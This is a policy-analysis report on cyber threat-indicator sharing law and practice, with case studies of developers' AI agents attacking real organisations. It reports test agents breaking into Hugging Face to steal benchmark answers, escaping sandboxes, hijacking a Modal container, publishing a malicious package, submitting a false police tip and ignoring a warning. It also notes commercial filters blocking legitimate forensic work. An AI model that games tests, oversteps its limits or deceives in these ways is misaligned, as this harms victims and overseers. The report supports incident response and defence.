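Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information not directly related to the threat. It could pass on the email address an attacker used to register a phishing domain, but should remove the names of bystanders in the same conversation. In the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), inspectors general from seven parts of the government reported no improper sharing of personal information in 2023 or 2024. They checked how government agencies handled indicators, so their findings are weak evidence about what companies send one another.

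The Act also limits what recipients may do. Under the U.S. Code, they must respect any lawful restriction the sender placed on an indicator, and they need written consent to use it on somebody else's systems. They also can't rely on the Act to destroy or seriously damage someone else's system, so a security firm that broke into an attacker's server to wipe it would have no protection under the Act. A hosting provider has much more freedom to act because it usually owns the machine, and its contract with the customer normally allows it to suspend the service.

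### A law that keeps expiring

Congress passed the Act with a ten-year term, and it expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it on November 12, but only until the end of January (McDonald Hopkins, *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*). On February 3, 2026, President Trump signed an extension to September 30 that also covered the earlier gap (the law firm Wiley, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A stopgap spending bill then moved the date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

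The Act is in force in early December 2026 but about to expire again. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reported that the House introduced another short-term spending bill on December 8 that would extend it. A ten-year renewal has support from both parties and the Trump administration. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that the House version of the annual defence bill includes one, but the Senate version does not. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and wants any long renewal to ban government pressure on social media companies to restrict speech.

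The retroactive extension helps companies that shared during the first lapse, but they could not have known it was coming. Anthropic was dealing with the GTG-1002 espionage campaign that autumn, so it may have sent some of its private warnings while the Act was not in force.

The lapses do not seem to have stopped much sharing. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. His members already had agreements and lawyers familiar with sharing. A small hosting provider deciding whether to join its first sharing group would probably be more cautious, and Daniel would not see the effect if it decided against joining.

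### Customers' conversations

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main American limit on disclosing what customers write. It generally forbids companies that provide communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. A company may give other records, such as names, IP addresses and login times, to another private company, but it generally needs a legal order or an exception to give them to the government.

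If the law applies to AI developers, they can give a suspect's account records to a hosting provider more easily than to the FBI, but they can't share the prompts with either unless an exception applies.

Exceptions allow a company to disclose content with the customer's consent or when necessary to protect its own rights or property. It may also give content to American authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure. The Poipet scam accounts might have qualified for this emergency exception because some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts.

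How far the law covers chatbots is unsettled. Congress wrote it for email and rented computing, and a prompt to ChatGPT is not a message to another person. The developer's services may still count as remote computing, but whether that protection applies depends partly on what else the developer may do with the content. A developer could also argue that customers consented to sharing when they accepted its privacy policy, but a court might want clearer consent.

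The 2015 Act removes much of this uncertainty for real cyber threat indicators. It permits sharing them "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrides the communications-privacy statutes, according to a legal article on Mondaq. The override covers only information necessary to describe or identify the threat. If an attacker pastes a command server's address into a prompt, the developer can share the address but would have trouble justifying sharing the whole conversation. When the 2015 Act lapses, sharing even the address depends on the older law and its exceptions.

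In Europe, the main constraint is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies to American developers that offer their services to people there. It covers all personal data, which can include an IP address if someone has a realistic way to link it to a person. A company needs a legal ground to share such data. For security work this is usually "legitimate interests", which applies when the sharing is necessary for a genuine purpose and the person's own interests do not outweigh that purpose. The regulation's preamble recognises network security as such a purpose, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate.

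A message with one server address, the times it was active and its role in an attack should pass this test fairly easily. A shared list of suspected fraudsters is riskier, because the GDPR has stricter rules for data about criminal offences. It also has stricter rules for data that reveals political opinions, as accounts in an influence campaign often do. A European host that receives a warning can suspend the server without telling the AI developer who the customer is, and will often have good reason to withhold that information.

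### Where the government wants the information to go

In its 2025 playbook on AI cybersecurity, CISA asks companies to send information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry. CISA can combine reports from several companies, warn likely victims and publish advice. But the playbook created no new legal protection, so companies that use it depend on the 2015 Act for legal protection. The playbook also sets no procedure for asking a host to suspend a server.

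In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an information-sharing and analysis centre for AI. Such centres already pass warnings among members in industries like finance and health care. The AI centre would be the first for a technology, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and would probably deal with threats such as sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. Of the government's plans, it is the closest to a channel for sharing signs of misuse.

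The planned AI information-sharing centre does not seem to have opened. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said in Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* that the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" and that he knew of no timeline. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already do among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement was nearly a year old by then, but it leaves out most of the organisations the centre could reach.

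In July 2026 the government started another scheme, GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that brings together AI developers and providers of essential services, such as banks, hospitals and energy companies. It handles software vulnerabilities, not indicators of misuse. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists the three functions in the June order behind it: coordinating scans for vulnerabilities, finding and confirming them, and organising repairs. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) likewise describes members sharing vulnerabilities that AI systems have discovered.

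The White House (2026) announcement uses one broader phrase, promising defenders "threat and remediation information." The rest of the announcement concerns flaws and patches, so the phrase probably means news of which flaws attackers are using. In the case of GTG-10007, the group that had AI agents search for unknown flaws in security products, Anthropic could use GOLD EAGLE to get those flaws fixed, but the clearinghouse has no stated role in passing on the addresses of the group's servers. GOLD EAGLE's members include developers of open-source AI models, though the government has not named them, and neither account names a hosting provider as a member.

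In October 2026 President Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that the plans did not include CISA, which already has many of these relationships. In November the task force discussed ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), a summary of a Reuters story. Those reports would come from victims, who may have an attacker's address but rarely know which AI model the attacker used.

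### The feed that lost its members

The government already runs a free feed that could carry indicators from AI developers. CISA started the feed, called Automated Indicator Sharing, in 2016. Companies, agencies and foreign partners can connect their security systems to it and exchange indicators in real time using the STIX and TAXII standards. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of DHS, CISA's parent department.

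| Year | All participants | Non-federal participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation in the feed in 2024 was 65% below its peak, although slightly higher than the year before. The volume of indicators recovered almost completely, mainly because of a cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of the feed's public collection and 83% of its federal one. The platform added more than four million entries to each collection, so the total may count many of the same indicators twice. The volume had collapsed earlier mainly because a federal agency that had been sharing about nine million entries stopped in 2022.

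The auditors mainly blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. They had recommended a recruitment strategy in 2024, and CISA had not finished carrying it out a year later. Poor recruitment is a better explanation for why few organisations joined than for why half of the members left between 2020 and 2021.

CISA officials described other problems to the auditors that may explain more of the losses:

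- Many security products did not fully support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII, so organisations had trouble loading the indicators into their own tools.
- Participants could not easily pick out the indicators relevant to their industry. Some had limited storage on their security equipment and preferred a smaller, more relevant feed.
- Federal agencies lacked money and staff for automated sharing, and some were reluctant to share outside the government.
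- Participants worried about false alarms. CISA has since added a score to each indicator to help them decide which to use.

The auditors questioned 135 participants, and the ten who answered found the feed useful. But organisations that had given up on the feed were probably less likely to reply. Even the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which the 2015 Act names as recipients, did not use the feed to receive indicators in 2023 and 2024.

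An AI developer could already send its indicators to CISA's feed, but the feed has only 87 non-federal participants, so most of the companies that need the indicators wouldn't receive them. When a criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, a fast feed would have helped only the companies connected to it. CISA also hides the identity of whoever supplied an indicator. This encourages companies to contribute, but a hosting provider that receives a server's address from the feed can't easily ask the developer what the server was doing.

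The feed may not last, either. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported that CISA would keep it running even if the 2015 Act lapsed. But the feed costs about $1 million a month, and CISA told the auditors it would review whether to keep it long term if the Act expired permanently.

### When a developer has to report

The sharing described so far is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models must also report certain incidents under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act.

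| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
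| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California's thresholds are high. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. None of the scams, influence campaigns or stolen-key cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have described would clearly qualify. A stolen API key, for example, lets the thief use a model but not copy its weights.

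The EU's definition is broader, since it includes harm that a model causes indirectly. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, adds deadlines for a first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for other serious harm. The code's cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks, so a campaign like GTG-1002 might now require a report within five days. A developer that has not signed the code could argue that a data theft with no serious harm to property falls outside the Act's own definition. Makers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, have a separate duty under the Act to report to national authorities.

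A hosting provider would normally see none of the reports that AI developers file with California or European authorities. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and lets its Office of Emergency Services pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. The office's annual summaries, due from 2027, will be anonymized. European authorities must also protect confidential business information. Officials could contact a host during an investigation, but neither law requires them to.

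The reports would not be much use to a host. A California report has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it does not have to include a server address. By day 15, an attacker may also have moved to another server. A developer that wants a server suspended still has to write to the host directly.

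These duties also leave a gap for AI agents that act on their own. If a developer's agent breaks into another company's systems and nobody gets hurt, California requires a report only if the agent deceived the developer in the way the law describes or caused harm on a catastrophic scale. The developer can still voluntarily warn the company and its hosting provider.

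## When developers' own agents attacked Hugging Face and other companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, datasets and small web applications. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out many steps with little or no human direction. No customer had asked for this attack, so OpenAI had no account to ban and no customer's privacy to protect, and it could shut the agents down itself. It was therefore much better placed to warn the victim than when a stranger misuses its models. But Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first, and the two companies took another week to learn that they were investigating the same attack.

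The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the open internet. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat. They had inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions, and broke in to steal them.

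### From the June alert to the July statement

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in late August. The table combines its dates with Hugging Face's.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | |
| July 5–7 | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal server, rebuild it and resume testing | |
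| July 9–10 | Agents use an outside server as a base, and OpenAI does not notice | |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI still does not notice | Agents enter production systems until Hugging Face cuts them off |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without naming a suspect |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | Hugging Face hears from OpenAI |
| July 19 | A new alert leads responders to stop the tests | |
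| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials and gets in touch again | Hugging Face confirms that the details match |
| July 21 | OpenAI publishes a statement | |

The June 27 alert was about suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found the agents leaving one another messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

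One warning did arrive quickly. OpenAI found the compromised server on July 5 and reported the flaw behind the compromise the next day to JFrog, which makes the server's software. Software companies are used to receiving such reports, and OpenAI knew which company to contact.

Hugging Face would also have benefited from a warning well before July. On May 26, agents in an unrelated training run found six Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed. The agents used some of them to create a repository on the site and set up programs there that relayed web traffic. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion. Even so, with a warning, Hugging Face could have cancelled the credentials, removed the relays and watched for similar activity, but OpenAI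 does not mention telling it at the time.

By July 17 the two companies were in contact because OpenAI had read Hugging Face's disclosure and wanted to know whether an attacker had reached its data. OpenAI had no reason yet to suspect its own agents, since the alert that led to them came two days later.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

By the time Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, its AI-assisted monitoring had spotted the intrusion and it had a log of more than 17,000 events. It had concluded that an autonomous agent system ran the whole attack. It had also extracted indicators of compromise, worked out which credentials the attacker had touched, and reported the incident to law enforcement. The disclosure did not include any of the indicators.

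Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from an unreleased OpenAI research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol running with reduced safeguards, but Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind it. The victim of such an attack sees commands, files and network addresses, but not the prompts or the model's name, and many capable models could have issued the same commands. The addresses did not help much either, because the agents worked through many short-lived machines and passed their instructions through public web services. Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safety rules bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but both guesses were wrong.

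AI developers' safeguards also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so the analysis sent none of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours when it would normally have taken days, but does not say how much time it lost to the refusals.

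On July 27 Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It covers 17,613 recovered actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs it retrieved from the agents' outside base while fighting off the intrusion, and compared them with its own records. Because the logs came from that base, the timeline begins two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

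noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the number of actions for each day. There were 3,779 on July 9 and 1,135 on July 10, so more than a quarter of the total came before the agents got in. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677.

Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, noted that the agents sent destructive commands to cloud services only as simulations. The intrusion was still serious. OpenAI counted 41 production machines on which the agents ran code and four private code repositories that they downloaded. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests.

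OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records differ on some times. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cites Hugging Face's finding that the agents first ran a command with full control of an outside server at 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI puts the first confirmed command of this kind at 11:34. The gap may come from incomplete logs or different standards for confirming a command. A hosting provider matching one of these times to a customer could easily check the wrong hours.

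### How the two investigations met

Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems set off an alert on July 19, but the alert did not point to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's security team examined a file that the agents had stored on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". The team used the file to find a single account there, which belonged to somebody whose login details had leaked. The agents had used the account since July 9 to store stolen credentials and files for later steps.

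OpenAI saved the contents of the account and found Hugging Face credentials among them. On July 20 it asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. It also reported that its own investigation had found two other details from OpenAI's, the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) enjoyed the fact that OpenAI found out it was responsible by asking for credentials to be revoked and learning that they already had been.

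A credential is usually a long random string, so two companies are very unlikely to hold the same one by coincidence. But the agents had found many Hugging Face credentials in public places, where an unrelated attacker could also have found them. OpenAI does not say whether the two matching credentials came from public places or from inside Hugging Face. It treats the match only as a sign that the incidents might be the same.

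The staging account was better evidence, because both companies had found it independently and an unrelated user was less likely to be using it for the same attack. But the account's registered owner was the wrong person to suspect, as with a stolen API key.

The server name was the most useful of the three because it pointed to a particular company. Anyone at OpenAI with a list of its servers could have recognised it. Hugging Face may have had more trouble interpreting it. Attackers often route their traffic through companies they have broken into, so OpenAI could have looked like another victim. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had found the name before July 20 or only noticed its significance when OpenAI called.

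OpenAI has not named Organization 1. It may be Docker Hub, a site where people share packaged software. OpenAI says the agents stored this kind of software on Organization 1's platform, and outside investigators found that the agents had uploaded some to Docker Hub. OpenAI began preserving and removing the public files in the account soon after the July 19 alert, but in describing its response, it does not say when it told the platform or the person whose login the agents had used.

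### What Modal could see

The outside server that the agents used as their base was hosted for a customer by Modal, a cloud company that lets developers run code without managing their own machines. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that the customer had put an application online that compiled and ran code sent by anyone on the internet, without requiring a login. The agents sent it their code and gained control of the customer's container, an isolated space for running software. Modal says they did not get out of the container or affect other customers.

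As the host, Modal could presumably identify the customer and see the container's traffic. This application's purpose was to run strangers' code, so a burst of unfamiliar programs would not have looked strange, but the outgoing connections might have. According to OpenAI, the agents used the container to query other companies' services with exposed credentials, send traffic through short-lived tunnels and post results to public text-sharing sites. On July 12 they also connected it to Hugging Face's private network.

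A security researcher might do some of these things too, and the customer's application appears to have been connected to security research. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) linked it to CyberGym, an earlier test by the researchers behind ExploitGym. One of them, Jingxuan He, told Bloomberg he did not know who had set up the application, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), so an outsider who wanted to warn the owner would have had to go through Modal.

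Modal does not say whether it or the customer noticed anything, or when anyone alerted it. If someone had sent Modal the application's address on July 9, it could have suspended that one container without taking other customers offline. The agents might have found another base, but they would have lost their tools and connections and had to start again. Modal could also have helped the customer add a login.

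The public learned of Modal's role from journalists on July 28, a week after OpenAI's first statement. OpenAI published an update the same day that mentioned accounts at other services but did not name the services. *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein, reports four accounts at four services. The agents used one account as a relay and one to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI may have warned these services privately. Its August report quotes Modal's assurance that its platform was not compromised, so by then OpenAI was in touch with Modal or had read its statement.

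### How much earlier a shared list could have helped

The table shows estimates of how long before July 20 OpenAI and Hugging Face could have made the connection if both had been adding indicators to a shared list and checking each other's entries.

| Date of the entry | What it could have contained | Days gained |
|---|---|---|
| July 10, from OpenAI | 14 Hugging Face user credentials that the agents had collected | 10 |
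| July 13, from Hugging Face | Whatever it had recovered on the day it cut the agents off | 7 |
| July 16, from Hugging Face | The indicators it had extracted by the time of its disclosure | 4 |
| July 17, from Hugging Face | The same indicators, sent in reply to OpenAI's enquiry | 3 |

Three or four days is the most realistic estimate. Hugging Face had certainly extracted some indicators by July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day. Seven days would have required Hugging Face to analyse the logs and share the results while still removing the agents from its systems.

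Even the shorter estimate depends on what the list contained. If it included the name of OpenAI's package server, an automatic check could have found the match within minutes. If it had only credentials and the staging account, OpenAI would have had to search the records of its own tests for them. The company had little reason to do that before July 19, unless it routinely compared the list with everything its agents did.

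A match on July 16 or 17 would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, which had already cut the agents off. OpenAI would probably have benefited more, because on July 19 agents in its tests broke into more of OpenAI's own infrastructure, gained administrator control of a group of cloud machines and read 956 stored secrets. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after that day's alert. OpenAI had allowed tests to continue after the June alert and resumed them after the July 5 discovery, so an earlier match might not have led it to stop them. But staff would have found it much harder to treat a break-in at another company as a technical nuisance.

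The July 10 entry is the only one in the table where a warning could have interfered with the attack on Hugging Face. At 09:41 UTC that day, an agent posted the 14 credentials where other agents could read them. The agents first got secrets out of Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on July 11, almost 19 hours later. If warned, Hugging Face could have cancelled the credentials in that time. The agents might have found others, but Hugging Face would also have known before the weekend to expect an attack.

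That warning would have required OpenAI to notice what its agents were collecting. Its responders had known since June 27 that agents were leaving one another messages, but the leaders of its response teams had not grasped the importance of this. OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, but by July 8 the agents had found another way to exchange messages on it.

Other companies had little to check their own records against, even after the two investigations came together. Hugging Face had good reason to hide working credentials in its public timeline, but it also replaced or removed server names and other indicators, so companies whose services the agents had used could not search their logs for them.

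In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* used only public information to describe many previously unknown actions by a swarm of 700 agents. It also reported that the agents had ignored a warning from Hugging Face. That warning would have been much more useful to OpenAI's staff, who could have stopped the test.

### Anthropic searches its own records

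OpenAI's statement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began it on Thursday, July 23, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day after seeing signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

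All three happened in test environments built by Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet by mistake.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of a fictional one in the test. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
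- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on Monday, July 27. It reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on July 30. Anthropic does not mention asking a hosting provider for help, although a provider usually has working contact details for its customers and can pass on a message without revealing who they are.

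The warnings were urgent even after the agents had finished their tests, because Claude had got in partly through weak passwords and pages without a login, which a criminal could also have found. The companies could not fix these weaknesses or replace the credentials Claude had taken until they knew about them. The company attacked in April did not know for about three months or more. Anthropic found the incidents within a day or two of starting its search, so most of the delay came from Anthropic not searching sooner. The weekend between the discovery and the first messages added three days.

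The second incident is a rare case of a developer naming a hosting service to which it gave indicators. Claude had published its package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python software. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic later told PyPI what had happened and gave it "the relevant indicators", which could help PyPI look for related accounts or files. It is less clear whether anyone warned the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package. Anthropic may not have been able to identify them.

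Anthropic then searched far more of its records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported in September that this search had brought the number of cases to four, all in tests built by the same partner, and that Anthropic had notified everyone affected. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also introduced an automatic check that runs during its tests and looks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. The check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If it works well, it could shorten a delay of months to minutes, although that person still has to find out whom to warn.

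### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token. It had also used link shorteners to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

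One incident involved PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. On July 18 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message Claude sent about one of the murders. In it, Claude claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

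The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, where it had sat since July, labeled as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though the gap from July 18 was 81 days, closer to three months. They were criticizing both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell them, so how long Anthropic knew can't be determined from the length of the delay alone.

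Anyone except Anthropic would have found it hard to discover what had happened. The website's host would have seen one visitor submit one form. The spam filter caught the message but did not detect that an AI had written it. The most useful warning was therefore a direct message to the police with enough detail to find the submission, and it worked as soon as Anthropic sent it.

Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is reasonable while the weaknesses remain, though it gives other website owners little to look for in their own records. The Philadelphia police identified themselves when they criticised the delay. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until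 it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this behaviour.

### Who noticed first, and how late the warnings came

| What the agents did | Who noticed first | Who warned the affected organisation | Time until the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI, after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion | 9 days |
| Used a Modal customer's container | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; journalists named Modal after 19 days |
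| Broke into three organisations during Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Anthropic, which had reached two of them by July 30 | About three months or more for the earliest |
| Published a malicious package on PyPI | PyPI, which removed it | Anthropic | Not stated |
| Sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | A spam filter, then Anthropic | Anthropic | 81 days |

Hugging Face fared better than most of the others largely because it had good monitoring. It also had an obvious reason to investigate, since the agents had spread through its production systems. The two companies that Anthropic reached in July did not know anyone had broken in. For organisations like these, the developer's records may be the only realistic way to find out, and a hosting provider would probably know even less than its customer.

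Searching those records was quick once someone started. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about a day after an alert, and Anthropic found incidents going back to April almost as quickly. Shared indicators could have saved OpenAI a few days, but they would not have helped the victims of Anthropic's agents, who had noticed nothing to share.

OpenAI's public statement made Anthropic aware that agents under test might have reached real companies, which a list of addresses would not have done. Anthropic found its own cases within three days of the statement, without needing an indicator from it. If OpenAI had published a similar warning after the June 27 alert, Anthropic might have looked almost a month earlier, before the false tip to the police.

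Developers may hesitate to give such warnings because doing so admits that their own systems caused the harm and gives the victim grounds for a complaint, and perhaps a lawsuit. In a threat report about a criminal, by contrast, the developer can present itself as the company that stopped the attack. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. A commenter on the post replied that the law requires intent, which would be hard to prove when the developer had not meant its agents to attack anyone.

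## Models run outside developers' platforms

OpenAI and Anthropic could trace what their test agents had done because the models ran on systems the companies controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that ability, because other people run the model on their own hardware. They can also retrain it to refuse less. The developer gets no prompts, account details or payments from these users and cannot cut off their access.

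Other companies and people may still hold some of the records, depending on where the model runs.

### Who holds the records

An attacker can run an open-weight model on their own computer or on a rented server. They can also pay a company that runs models for customers (an inference provider), or use a model server that someone else has accidentally left open to the internet.

| Where the model runs | Who may have the prompts | Who knows something about the user | Who can stop it |
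|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own machine | Only the attacker | The internet provider, which knows the subscriber | Police, by seizing the machine |
| Rented server | The attacker, and the host if it copies the disk | The host | The host |
| Inference provider | The provider, if it keeps them | The provider | The provider |
| Stranger's exposed server | The server's owner, if the server logs them | The owner, who may have an IP address | The owner or the owner's host |

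A model running on the attacker's own machine is the hardest to detect. The site that supplied the weights may have logged the download, but the log for a popular model will also include a very large number of other users.

A company that rents out servers has its usual customer records, but from the outside a criminal's model looks much like a start-up's. An inference provider can see nearly as much as a developer can, but a small provider may have nobody to investigate misuse. Most inference providers other than Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also outside the Frontier Model Forum.

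Stolen API keys are a different problem, because the thief's requests still reach the developer.

### Malware that queried Hugging Face

In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, found malware in emails to government offices. The emails came from compromised accounts and impersonated ministry officials, according to The Hacker News (2025). CERT-UA calls the malware LameHug. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls it PROMPTSTEAL and attributes it to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. This operation was the first in which the Google team had seen malware query a language model.

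The program was disguised as an image generator. While the victim used it, the malware sent fixed prompts in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face's online service. It used one prompt to get Windows commands for collecting information about the computer and its network, and another to get commands for copying the user's documents into a folder. It then ran whatever commands the model returned and sent the results to a server the hackers controlled.

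Alibaba had made the model but was not running it, so it had nothing to report. Hugging Face's service received the requests from malware on the victims' computers, so its logs could have helped CERT-UA find infected offices. The logs would have been less useful for finding the hackers, because the malware probably used stolen access tokens, which work like API keys. But cancelling the tokens would have stopped existing copies of the malware from getting commands. Google Threat Intelligence Group does not mention warning Hugging Face or whichever company hosted the hackers' server.

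Google could act much more directly against PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that contained an API key for Google's own Gemini model and prompted it to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the program and used what it learned to improve Gemini's safeguards. In the LameHug case, the investigators would have had to persuade another company to take these steps.

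LameHug also left traces unrelated to Alibaba or Hugging Face. Splunk's *Analytics Story* advises defenders to look for the series of system commands, the copying of files into a particular folder, and the type of email attachment that delivered the malware. The model's commands could vary slightly each time, but the hackers still wanted the same information. MITRE ATT&CK lists both the calls to Hugging Face and the transfer of stolen files to the hackers' servers, so a defender who missed one might notice the other.

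The hackers may have gained very little by using a model. Süleyman Özarslan, a co-founder of the security firm Picus, said in eSecurity Planet's *APT28’s Toolkit* that LameHug was "arguably the most inefficient malware design I've seen in years". The malware requested standard commands from an outside service, although the hackers could have written them into the program. Relying on that service also meant an outside company could interrupt the attack.

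### PromptLock

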